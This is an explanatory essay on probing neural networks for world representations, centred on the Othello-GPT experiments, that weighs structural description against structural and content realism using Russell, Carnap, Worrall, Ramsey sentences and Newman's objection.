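# Probing and world representations in neural networks: structural description or structural realism

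## Probing, world states and the three claims at issue

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network's internal activity carries. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a second, much smaller program to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. The fact may be a simple one about the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or it may concern a situation that the input implies without stating. For example, researchers have recovered the coordinates of cities from language models given only the cities' names, and the position on a game board from a network given only a list of moves.

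People disagree about which of three claims such a recovery justifies. The most cautious is that the researcher has found a description of structure that fits the network's activity. A bolder claim is that the network has that structure whether or not anyone probes it. The boldest is that the network represents the board or the map, and so can be wrong about it. Much of the argument comes from the philosophy of science, where people have asked for about a century what it means to know only the structure of something.

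### Activations, probes and held-out tests

The networks discussed here process their input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation. An activation of 512 numbers specifies a point in a 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map.

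A probe turns such a point into a guess about the chosen fact, such as whether a certain square of a board is black, white or empty. A linear probe uses only weighted sums. For each of the three answers, it multiplies every number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the largest total. If x is the activation and W is a table with three rows of 512 weights, the three totals are Wx. Training the probe means adjusting W so that the right answer has the largest total as often as possible. A linear probe can only divide the space of activations with flat boundaries.

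A non-linear probe computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and takes weighted sums of the results, or W₁ max(0, W₂x) in symbols. This lets the boundaries bend, and adding intermediate sums lets them bend more. The choice of probe affects what a result means. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), which draws on the study of brains, treats the form of the mapping as the hypothesis about how the network arranges its information. Success with a linear probe is evidence of a simple arrangement, but if only a non-linear probe succeeds, it is less clear how much of the result comes from the probe's own computation.

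A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising its examples, so researchers report its error on data held out from training. Low held-out error means that the link between activation and fact extends beyond the training examples. To judge how much of the probe's success is due to the network, researchers also need baselines. One is the error of always giving the most common answer. Another is the error of the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random. A probe can often recover something from this copy, because random weights scramble the input without erasing it. The drop in error from the untrained copy to the trained network is a rough measure of what training contributed.

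### Othello-GPT, the 2022 starting point

Most of the later argument refers back to one experiment with the board game Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves determines the board position but doesn't give it directly, because a disc that Black placed early may be white ten moves later and black again after that. The board position is the world state in this case, meaning the situation behind the input that the input does not explicitly show.

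In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the GPT type, the design behind many chatbots, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. The network received no rules, no board and no information that squares B4 and C4 are neighbours. It has eight layers, each producing activations of 512 numbers. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, give its size as 25 million weights.

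Li and colleagues used two sets of training data. One came from about 140,000 championship games between human players, a fifth of which they kept for testing. The other contained 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The network trained on synthetic games ranked an illegal move first in only 0.01% of test positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation cannot explain the low error rate, because another copy still had an error of just 0.02% on games it had never seen after training on 20 million games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of all possible games.

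Many different internal processes might produce legal moves, so the researchers examined the network's activations. For each layer, they trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as "black", "white" or "empty". They used 80% of the data for training and the rest for scoring. The table gives held-out error at the layer where each kind of probe did best on the synthetic version.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship version | Synthetic version |
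|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 3 | 27.6% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear, layer 7 | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would give an error of about 47%. Every error in the table is well below that, even for the untrained network, so the untrained network is the more useful baseline. Training the network lowers the linear probe's error by about seven percentage points and the non-linear probe's by more than 24. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represents the board at all, it does not do so in a simple linear form. This conclusion turned out to be wrong, because linear probes exceed 99% accuracy when the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

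Even the modest linear result of 2022 may reflect little tracking of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a predictor that didn't use the network. For each square, it received facts such as whether anyone had played there, which player, and how many moves ago, and it never simulated a flip. It was right 80% of the time, about as often as the best linear probe of 2022. The non-linear probe was right more than 98% of the time, well above this baseline. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled positions differently. Garg also assigned whole games to either the training or the test set, whereas the 2022 study split its activations at random, so positions from one game could appear in both sets, making its test somewhat easier.

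*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different worry about non-linear probes, that the probe may have computed the board itself when the network did not. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough decoder could work it out from the moves alone. The untrained baseline partly answers this worry. Given an untrained network's activations, which scramble the same moves, the same kind of probe gets more than a quarter of the squares wrong, so it cannot do the whole computation unaided. But a trained network might encode the moves in a more convenient form, from which the probe finishes computing the board, and the error rates cannot rule that out.

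### Structure and isomorphism

To say more than "a probe can recover the board", one needs a definition of structure, and a very small board is enough to give it. Take a strip of three squares (left, middle and right) with a single disc on it. Suppose that a toy network produces activations of two numbers each:

- p = (0.1, 0.7) when the disc is on the left,
- q = (0.5, 0.2) when it is in the middle,
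- r = (0.9, 0.6) when it is on the right.

The left square is next to the middle one, and the middle square is next to the right one, but the left and right squares are not next to each other. When the activations are sorted by their first number, p is next to q and q is next to r, but p is not next to r. If we match left with p, middle with q and right with r, two squares are neighbours exactly when their matching activations are neighbours. A one-to-one matching like this, under which every relation in one set corresponds to a relation in the other, is an isomorphism. The structure of the strip is what it shares with everything isomorphic to it, in this case three items in a row.

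The mirror-image matching, left with r and right with p, is also an isomorphism, so the structure does not determine which activation goes with which square. Whether a matching is an isomorphism also depends on the relation one picks. Sorting the activations by their second number gives the order q, r, p, and the original matching then fails because left and middle are neighbours but p and q are not.

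Othello-GPT requires a slightly looser notion, because many move lists lead to the same board and need not produce the same activation. The matching therefore has to pair each board with a group of activations. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define a world model as a homomorphic image of the world, a simplified copy in which many states of the original may share one state of the copy. They also require the map from activations to this copy to belong to a class of simple functions, such as linear functions, that the researcher fixes in advance. Without that limit, they point out, one could choose any function of the activations and call its output the world model.

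### Decodability and the three stronger claims

The probing result is a claim of decodability, which means that a probe of a stated kind predicts the board from the activations with less error than the baselines, on positions held out from its training. The claim would be false if the error on those positions were no lower for the trained network than for the untrained one. It is true for Othello-GPT, and nobody in the debate disputes it.

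A structural description goes beyond this by specifying how the items are related, but not what the items or relations are. Li and colleagues supplied a rudimentary one. The weights of each of their 64 probes can be treated as a point in space, and when they reduced these points to three dimensions for a plot, the points for neighbouring squares on the board tended to lie near each other. The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, an account for general readers by the study's lead author, likens the shape to a cloth draped over a ball. The probes for an untrained network gave a more jumbled grid, though not a wholly random one. Because the researchers trained the probes using the real board as labels, the plot describes what can be fitted to the network's activity and need not describe the network itself. A structural description is false if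 some relation it ascribes to the activations does not hold among them under the stated way of decoding.

Structural realism about the network is the claim that the network's own states have the described structure, whatever probe one uses to find it. Someone who holds this about Othello-GPT thinks that the arrangement found with the 64 probes was there before anyone trained the probes. The claim would be false if the board-like arrangement appeared only with one decoding method, and other methods that recover the board equally well from the same activations showed an incompatible arrangement.

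Content realism is the claim that the network's states represent the board, and can therefore misrepresent it. A row of three pebbles has the structure of the three-square strip, but it is not about the strip and cannot be mistaken about it. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish what a probe can show from what representation requires. A probe shows that a state carries information. Interventions, experiments that change the activations directly and observe the effect on the output, test whether the network uses that information, and Li and colleagues carried out some of these as well. On Millière and Buckner's account, even probes and interventions together do not show that a state can be correct or incorrect. That requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Philosophers usually base such a theory on the history that selected the state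 for its function, which for a network is its training. Suppose that Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, and that a probe decodes its activation as "white on E6" when the disc on E6 is black. Content realism about Othello-GPT would be false if nothing in the network's training or operation made that activation an error about E6, rather than just a cause of the illegal prediction.

These claims do not form a sequence in which each presupposes the one before. One can accept that the network has the structure and deny that it represents anything, as with the pebbles. One can also accept that it represents the board and deny that it has the structure, because some theories of content require only that a state reliably carry information about a thing and have the function of doing so. On such a theory, 64 unconnected states, one for each square, could represent the board even if their arrangement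 did not otherwise resemble the board's.

Two philosophers named Ramsey are relevant to the dispute. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who died in 1930, found a way to rewrite a scientific theory without its theoretical terms by replacing them with "there is some." His method shows how much a purely structural claim commits anyone to, so it bears on the difference between describing a structure and being a realist about it. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey, a contemporary philosopher of cognitive science, posed the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to show that it functions as one. This bears on content realism, and a network could have every structural feature that a theory ascribes to it and still fail this challenge.

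## The view that probing gives only a structural description

Someone can accept every accuracy figure for Othello-GPT and still think the experiment shows little about the network. On this view, the researcher has found a way to sort activations that matches board positions, and it works on new games, so the match isn't a coincidence. But the board, the discs and the colours come from the person who trained the probe, and the experiment adds only a pattern of relations. Philosophers developed this position long before anyone probed a neural network, to describe what we can learn about matter from physics.

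### Russell, Carnap and Worrall on structure

Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that we never perceive physical objects directly, only their effects on our senses, and that we can learn from these effects how the objects relate to one another but not what they are like in themselves. Votsis (2020), in *A Brief Intro*, identifies two assumptions in Russell's full version of 1927, that different perceptions have different causes and that the relations among perceptions have the same mathematical properties as the relations among their causes. If someone hears three notes as rising in pitch, some relation must put their causes in a corresponding order, but the listener can't tell from the notes what that relation is. Russell concluded that the right attitude to the physical world is "complete agnosticism as regards all but its mathematical properties".

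A purely structural description gives very little information. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, point out that the items in a structure have no features of their own, so three people of different heights have the same structure as three books of different prices or three suitcases of different weights. A description of that structure alone wouldn't distinguish the people from the suitcases. The mathematician Max Newman made a stronger objection in 1928, that purely structural knowledge is almost empty.

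Rudolf Carnap, a member of the Vienna Circle, argued in 1928 that an objective science should describe only the pattern of relations among sensations, because people can compare that pattern but not the sensations themselves. His illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes at length, is a railway map of Europe and Asia that shows lines and stations but no names or true distances. To work out which dot is which station, one starts with the junctions where the most lines meet. If twenty junctions have eight lines each, counting the stations between each of these and the next junction along every line will probably tell them apart, and if it doesn't, one can compare their neighbours. If two stations still had matching connections however far one traced them, Carnap would bring in other relations, such as roads or telephone lines. If no relation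 known to science separated them, he held, there would be no objective difference between them.

John Worrall revived the idea in 1989 to explain how physics could keep succeeding even as physicists changed their views about what exists. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory described it as a disturbance in an electromagnetic field, but kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall called this continuity "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). He proposed that we believe successful theories' claims about structure and suspend judgement on the nature of the things that have that structure. Philosophers call this epistemic structural realism, because it concerns what we can know.

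Saying that a probe gives "only a structural description" can mean two different things. The first is that our knowledge is limited, in the spirit of Russell and Worrall. On this reading, the network really has a board-like arrangement among its activations, but probing cannot tell us whether that arrangement stands for anything. Unlike Russell's hidden objects, the activations can be observed directly. A researcher can read all 512 numbers, and only their significance remains unknown. Someone who takes this reading accepts structural realism about the network and is agnostic about content realism.

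Alternatively, the structure may lie only in our description. Bas van Fraassen defends a non-realist structuralism about science, on which accepting a theory requires believing only that it is right about what we can observe. On the equivalent view of probes, the board-like arrangement is a convenient summary of what one decoder can do, and another decoder might yield a different summary that is just as good. This reading denies structural realism about the network, so it needs more support than the modest reading. Three arguments from the practice of probing might provide that support.

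### Who supplies the labels

A probe can only output the categories that the researcher has chosen. Li and colleagues used "black", "white" and "empty". In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network with different categories. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), so a black disc that isn't flipped is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. They trained a separate probe for each layer and tested it on 1,000 new games. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

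| Method | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most common state of that square at that point in the game, without the network | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra explains the gap between the two linear probes. For a given disc, let m be +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be +1 if the current player is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product m × t. Suppose the network's activations carry m and t separately. A linear probe can form a sum am + bt + k, with weights a and b and a constant k, but it cannot multiply m by t. The sum is k + a + b or k − a − b when the disc is black, and k + a − b or k − a + b when it is white. Both pairs average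 k, so no choice of a, b and k can make the sum positive for both black cases and negative for both white ones.

The 75% is also roughly what a decoder would score if it could tell only which squares were occupied. About 53% of squares were empty in Li and colleagues' data, and guessing the colour of the rest would get half of them right, for a total of 76 or 77%.

This episode seems to support the view that structure lies in our description. The network didn't change between 2022 and 2023, but the published account of its structure went from non-linear to linear because researchers tried different labels. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One person could call this a non-linear code for distance, while another could call it a linear code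 for squared distance, the quantity the model needs for Newton's law of gravitation. Weighted sums of Othello-GPT's activations can also recover more than the board. When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "flipped" and "not flipped" on the latest move, linear probes reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100, a measure that counts both missed flips and false alarms, so one researcher could describe the activations as a board and another as a record of changes to it.

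But if the labelling were arbitrary, "black" and "white" should have worked as well as "mine" and "yours". The researchers chose which labels to try but could not decide which would succeed. Renaming "mine" and "yours" as "A" and "B" would not affect a linear probe's accuracy, whereas swapping the two groups on alternate moves lowers it by about 25 percentage points. So although the names are conventional, the grouping is not, at least for someone who decodes with weighted sums.

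A defender of the description view can reply that the result depends on restricting probes to weighted sums, since a non-linear probe does almost as well with the original labels. One reason to favour weighted sums is that the network's own layers take weighted sums of activations, so a neuron in the next layer can directly pick up a fact that a linear probe can read. Evidence from the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, doesn't depend on board labels. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads draw only on the current player's moves and others only on the opponent's. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also report "mine" and "yours" heads in Othello-GPT.

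Editing the activations, by contrast, doesn't help to choose between the labels. Nanda and colleagues altered activations to flip one disc, then counted the errors in the network's predicted moves, judged by the altered board. Without an edit, there were 2.72 errors on average. Pushing the activations along a "mine" or "yours" direction reduced this to 0.10, and an edit based on the non-linear black-and-white probe reduced it to 0.12. Similar results are expected, because at any one moment changing a disc's colour is the same as changing its owner. Still, the accuracies and the attention heads together make the recoding look much more like a discovery about the network than a choice of vocabulary.

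### Openings that structure cannot tell apart

Carnap's indistinguishable stations have a counterpart in Othello. In the usual notation, letters label the columns from left to right and numbers the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on e4 and d5. Black moves first and has four legal moves: d3, c4, f5 and e6.

The Othello starting position has four symmetries: leaving the board as it is, a half turn, and a reflection in each of the two long diagonals. Each maps black discs to black discs and white to white. The half turn takes d3 to e6, one reflection takes it to c4, and the other takes it to f5. Applying any of these symmetries to every move of a legal game gives another legal game. Suppose we have matched the network's activations to board positions so that all the relations correspond. They still correspond if we turn every board in the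 matching by 180 degrees. A purely structural description therefore cannot settle whether a given activation goes with an opening on d3 or on e6. The same reasoning sorts the 60 playable squares into 18 groups, and a structural description cannot distinguish the squares within a group until someone has named at least one of them.

Li and colleagues list the opening moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, which are the legal ones if the four central discs swap colours. Their board is the mirror image of the standard one, and no structural fact about Othello makes either board the correct one.

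The obvious reply is that the network receives a different symbol for each move, so the symbol for d3 produces one activation and the symbol for e6 another. A single symbol is enough to settle which square is which, because every symmetry of the board except the identity moves d3. But a defender of the description view can then ask what makes that symbol the symbol for d3. Li and colleagues drew their synthetic games uniformly from all possible games. If they had numbered the squares from the opposite corner, the training data would have had the same statistics, and a network trained on it could not have reflected the difference. The link between the symbol and its square therefore depends on the people who wrote the files.

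Unequal data can supply some of the information that the symbols lack. Li and colleagues' skewed training set left out every game that began with C5. None of the three symmetries that move squares preserves that gap, so one could in principle identify the remaining openings by their relation to the missing one. This is Carnap's remedy of adding another relation, here how often each opening occurs.

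The argument from symmetry is sound, but it supports only the modest reading. It leaves at most four equally good ways to match squares with activations, and all four agree on which squares are neighbours, which discs a move traps and which positions can follow which. Someone who thinks the network has this structure can accept the ambiguity without changing their view.

### Distances that a linear probe leaves open

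Finally, the accuracy of a linear probe cannot establish that the network contains something shaped like a board, although Li and colleagues' plot, in which the probes for neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, suggests this. Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is any reversible combination of rotating, stretching and shearing. If the old probe had weights W, a new probe with weights WA⁻¹ computes WA⁻¹Ax = Wx, so it gives the same answers on the distorted activations as the old probe gave on the originals.

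The three-square strip, with its activations p = (0.1, 0.7) for left, q = (0.5, 0.2) for middle and r = (0.9, 0.6) for right, shows how much can change without affecting the answers. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two numbers in an activation. A linear probe with these three totals gets every case right:

- left: x₂
- middle: 2x₁ − 2x₂
- right: x₁

For q the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, so the probe classifies q as "middle". If we multiply the second number of every activation by ten and divide the probe's weights for that number by ten, all the totals stay the same but the distances between the activations change.

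| Activations | Squares | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | left and middle, neighbours | 0.64 | 5.02 |
| q and r | middle and right, neighbours | 0.57 | 4.02 |
| p and r | left and right, not neighbours | 0.81 | 1.28 |

Before the change, the activations for the two ends of the strip are the farthest apart. Afterwards they are the closest together, yet the probe is just as accurate. The probe's weights are no more reliable than its accuracy as a guide to the network's geometry, because they change along with the activations. The same caution applies to the linear probes that recover cities' coordinates from language models, because the fitted weights may do some of the stretching that turns activations into a map.

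Nobody has distorted the network itself, which has one set of activations with definite distances that a researcher can measure without training a probe. The argument therefore exposes a gap in one kind of evidence but doesn't show that the geometry is invented. A defender of the description view can reply that, if the next layer begins by taking weighted sums, we can make the same adjustment inside the network by distorting the activations and correcting the next layer's weights to compensate. The network would then have different internal distances but the same output for every input, which suggests that the distances made no difference to what it does. This reply is weaker for Othello-GPT, because GPT-type networks usually rescale each activation according to the spread of its numbers before taking weighted sums, and a stretch that altered the distances would generally disturb that step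 too.

Some structure also survives every such distortion. Points on a straight line stay on one, and groups separated by a flat boundary can still be separated by one. If no linear probe can read black and white from x, none can read them from Ax either, so the gap between 75.0% and 99.6% would be the same however we stretched the activations. We can learn about groupings and flat boundaries from a linear probe's success, but not about lengths or angles.

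### What five papers show about researchers' assumptions

If the description view is right, it might already show in how researchers talk about networks. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) looks for such assumptions in the literature. Culcu searched four databases for well-cited papers from 2005 to 2025, found 27 candidates, and narrowed them to ten and then to five. Culcu classified these by whether they treat neurons and features as things in their own right or only as nodes in a web of relations, and by whether they treat structure as discovered or imposed by researchers. Culcu classified three of the five as "structural idealism", the view that structures are constructs people impose in order to organise and predict, and placed the other two under positions on whether objects exist apart from structures. Culcu classified none as structural realism.

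Five papers are too few to show much. Even if 45% of papers in the field were realist, a random sample of five would include no realist paper about one time in 20. Culcu's sample was also not random, since papers were kept partly for being comprehensible to a single reader, who also did all the coding. The review explains only one classification in detail, that of Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and a key quotation there concerns why people want explanations of models rather than where a network's structure comes from. The other four papers cover interpretability methods, realism about science, reasoning with ontologies and explainable reinforcement learning, and Culcu describes none of the five as a probing study.

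Probing studies might well have given Culcu a different result. Culcu counts words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as signs that authors treat structure as discovered, and Li and colleagues write in their abstract that they "uncover evidence" of an internal representation. Nanda and colleagues set out to check that their probes had found "a true world model", though they allow that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Machine learning also has explicit structural realists. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) ties truth to mechanisms that stay the same under change, and defends this by appealing to structural realism and to a thought experiment by Moritz Schlick, in which an intelligent being in an inverted world discovers the same laws of nature as we do.

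The review also conflates two kinds of dependence. It defines structural idealism in terms of human constructs, but summarises its finding as a tendency to treat representations as "model-dependent constructions", shaped by architecture, data and training. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares world models to maps for action. The models of a bat and a bee share structure where the animals' ways of life overlap and differ elsewhere, and neither is more correct in any absolute sense. On this account, a model's structure depends heavily on what the animal or network has to do, but not on who is studying it. A researcher could agree that training built the "mine" and "yours" grouping, and that another task would have built something else, and still be a structural realist about Othello-GPT.

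## Ramsey sentences and the objection that structure alone says too little

If Max Newman's objection to Russell is right, the structural realist's claim about Othello-GPT may be true of almost any network. To judge how widely the objection applies, we need an exact way to state only a theory's structure and observable consequences.

### Frank Ramsey's method

Write a theory as T(t₁, …, tₙ; o₁, …, oₘ). The o's are terms we already understand, usually because they describe things we can observe. The t's are theoretical terms, such as "electron" or "positive charge". In 1929 Frank Ramsey proposed replacing each theoretical term with a variable and putting "there are" in front:

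there are X₁, …, Xₙ such that T(X₁, …, Xₙ; o₁, …, oₘ).

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. The variables can stand for properties and relations as well as for things. A small theory of static electricity, which extends an example from Frigg and Votsis, shows how it works:

- Every rubbed glass rod has positive charge.
- Every rubbed amber rod has negative charge.
- Anything with positive charge attracts anything with negative charge.

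Suppose the two kinds of charge are theoretical, while rods, rubbing and attraction are observable. The Ramsey sentence is then "There are properties X and Y such that every rubbed glass rod has X, every rubbed amber rod has Y, and anything with X attracts anything with Y." Charge no longer appears, but it still follows that rubbed glass rods attract rubbed amber rods, which is the theory's one observable prediction. A theory and its Ramsey sentence always have the same observable consequences.

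In the 1960s the philosopher Grover Maxwell used Ramsey sentences to explain how we can know about things we never observe. On his view, we know them only by description, as whatever stands in the relations the theory specifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this does not eliminate unobservable things, since a Ramsey sentence still implies that they exist. A Ramsey sentence seems to give structural realists exactly what they want, because it commits them to the structure of unobservable things without describing their nature.

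### Newman's proof

Newman showed that this commitment may amount to very little. For any structure with k items, any collection of k things has relations that give it that structure.

The proof depends on what counts as a relation. Mathematicians usually identify a relation with the set of ordered pairs it holds between. On a domain containing only Philip of Macedon and his son Alexander, for example, "is the father of" is the set whose only member is the pair (Philip, Alexander). Any other set of pairs is also a relation, even if nobody has a word for it. Given this, the proof takes three steps:

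1. Match the k items of the structure one-to-one with the k things, in any way you like. Write f(a) for the thing matched with item a.
2. For each relation R in the structure, collect every pair (f(a), f(b)) for which R holds between a and b. Call this set R*.
3. R* is a set of pairs, so it is a relation among the things. It holds between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b, so the matching is an isomorphism.

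Relations among three or more items work the same way, with longer lists in place of pairs. If there are more than k things, one can pick k of them and ignore the rest.

In the three-square strip, the neighbour relation consists of (left, middle), (middle, right) and the same two pairs reversed. We can match left with the Moon, middle with a teapot and right with Lake Geneva. Replacing each square in the pairs with its match gives a relation that links the teapot to the Moon and to Lake Geneva, but doesn't link those two to each other. Under this relation, the three things have the same structure as the strip.

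The same goes for the toy network's activations p, q and r. Sorting them by their first number correctly put q in the middle. But Newman's construction ignores the numbers, so we can also match the middle square with p and get a relation that puts p between q and r. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Three of these relations have the structure of the strip, one for each choice of middle item. They exist for any three distinct activations, including those of an untrained network. The bare claim that some relation arranges the activations like the strip would therefore be false only if there were fewer than three distinct activations, for instance because the network produced the same numbers for "left" and "right".

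This is a serious problem for Russell. If we know only the structure of the physical world, then "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", as William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman put it in 1985 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We could discover how many things there are, and everything else would follow from set theory. Russell could reply that he meant a particular relation among physical things, not just any set of pairs, but he would have to go beyond structure to say which one.

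### The sharper version

Newman's proof doesn't apply directly to Ramsey sentences, because they keep their observable terms. If a sentence is about glass rods, we can't match the rods with teapots. Demopoulos and Friedman adapted the argument to this case, and Jeffery Ketland worked out a precise version in 2004. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (Ketland 2013) summarizes the result: a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has an empirically correct model with the right number of unobservable things.

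A model here is a collection of things, with relations among them, of which the theory is true. It is empirically correct if its observable part matches the observable world. The right number is however many unobservable things there actually are. Both directions of the result have short proofs:

- Suppose there is such a model. Leave its observable part alone and match its unobservable things one-to-one with the actual ones, which is possible because the numbers agree. Then carry the model's theoretical relations across the matching, as Newman did. The theory is true of the relations this produces, so there are relations of the kind the Ramsey sentence requires.
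- Suppose the Ramsey sentence is true. Then some relations among actual things satisfy the theory. Those things and relations are themselves a model, and it has the right observable part and the right number of unobservable things.

The electrical example has unobservable properties but no unobservable things to count, so its Ramsey sentence should be true whenever the prediction about rods is. Suppose every rubbed glass rod attracts every rubbed amber rod. Let X be the property of being a rubbed glass rod and Y the property of being a rubbed amber rod. Then all three conditions hold. Someone who doesn't believe in electric charge could therefore still accept the sentence.

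The Ramsey sentence of a theory that makes false predictions is always false, however many things the universe contains. For example, if one rubbed glass rod fails to attract one rubbed amber rod, the electrical Ramsey sentence is false. People often summarise the objection as the claim that a Ramsey sentence specifies only how many objects exist, which Ketland considers a misreading. Ketland's example is a 2007 paper in which John Worrall, defending structural realism, presented the objection as the claim that a Ramsey sentence amounts to "a mere cardinality constraint".

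A Ramsey sentence adds nothing to the theory's observable success except a claim about how many things there are. Ketland's complaint is that a structuralist who relies on Ramsey sentences therefore holds almost the same position as van Fraassen, who is not a realist. This is harder to answer than the objection that structure gives only a number, since a structuralist can easily reply to that by pointing out that physics does more than count things.

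Some philosophers, including Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi in 2006, point out in reply that words like "extended" apply to both observable and unobservable things, so a Ramsey sentence could keep such words and have more content about the unobservable world. Demopoulos answered in 2011 that the sentence's content would still be the theory's observational content plus a claim about how many things there are. Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content, but think that this content, properly understood, is enough for a form of realism. Other replies restrict which relations count.

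### A Ramsey sentence for Othello-GPT

Newman and the philosophers who developed his objection were writing about physics, so the application to Othello-GPT that follows is a reconstruction. We first need to state the finding as a theory. Let s be a legal list of moves and h(s) the activation it produces at some chosen layer. A realist about the board might say:

- The network has an internal board variable, whose value after s depends only on h(s).
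- When a player makes a further move m, the new value follows from the old one and m by Othello's rule for placing and flipping discs.
- The network predicts the moves that are legal on the board given by this value.

The moves and the network's predictions are like the observable terms in physics, and we can keep them. We can also keep h(s), since a researcher can record it. The theoretical terms are the board variable, its update rule and the read-out that turns its value into predictions. Replacing these with variables gives the Ramsey sentence. There are X, U and R such that, for every legal list s and legal next move m:

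- X(h(s followed by m)) = U(X(h(s)), m),
- the moves predicted after s are R(X(h(s))),
- the values of X, together with U and R, have the same structure as the positions of Othello together with its rules.

The last condition is there to make the sentence demanding. Without it, X could simply be the activation itself.

Now make two assumptions. The first, correct play, is that after every legal list the network predicts exactly the legal moves. The second, distinct states, is that lists leading to different positions produce different activations, where a position includes whose turn it is. If any function of the activations may serve as X, the Ramsey sentence follows:

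1. For each position, put the activations from all the lists that lead to it into one group. For example, the openings d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 lead to the same position, so their activations belong together.
2. By distinct states, no activation belongs to two groups. Positions and groups therefore match one-to-one. Let X(a) be the group that contains activation a.
3. Carry the rules for placing and flipping discs across this matching. If move m turns position P into position Q, let U take P's group and m to Q's group. The update condition now holds for every list.
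4. Carry the legal moves across too, by letting R take each group to the moves that are legal in its position. After either of the two openings above, these are c5 and e3. By correct play, the network predicts exactly these moves, so the read-out condition holds.
5. The groups have the same structure as the positions, because we copied U and R from the rules of Othello.

The argument requires no trained probe, and it would work equally well if the activations for each position were scattered at random through the 512-dimensional space.

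The assumptions are idealised but not far-fetched. The network trained on synthetic games almost never ranked an illegal move first, although this is weaker than predicting every legal move and no others. Distinct states may not require training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network used in GPT models, almost surely gives different activations to different inputs when its weights are random. The proof treats numbers as infinitely precise and covers all the activations that a layer produces for a list of moves, not just those for the latest move. With those qualifications, an untrained copy of Othello-GPT already has all the distinct states it needs, and training adds only the correct play.

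Even then, the Ramsey sentence still has some content. Suppose a late layer encoded only the legal moves. Finished games have no legal moves left, so they would all produce the same activation there, and no X could recover their different final positions. The sentence would be false of that layer even if the network's predictions were perfect.

However, the Ramsey sentence doesn't settle whether the network tracks a board or does something else that leads to the same predictions. On a rival theory, the network stores the list of moves and looks up the legal replies in an enormous table. If different lists always produce different activations, the same kind of construction makes this theory's Ramsey sentence true as well. The two Ramsey sentences are therefore compatible. Jane English argued in 1973 that this is unavoidable, because Ramsey sentences that contradict each other must differ in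 their observable consequences (as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The original theories do seem to conflict, so their Ramsey sentences leave out something that matters to the dispute.

Newman's objection still applies to networks, even though researchers can observe the activations directly, because seeing the activations doesn't settle which relations among them matter. Similarly, the Moon, the teapot and Lake Geneva had the structure of the strip even though we could see all three.

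### Unrestricted maps and interventions

A better reply is that the Ramsey sentence leaves out the most important evidence, the results of interventions. If we added those results to the observable facts the theory has to fit, an arbitrary grouping of activations would seem much less likely to fit them.

Sutter and colleagues show that interventions alone don't solve the problem. They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a network might be given four items and have to answer "yes" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results.

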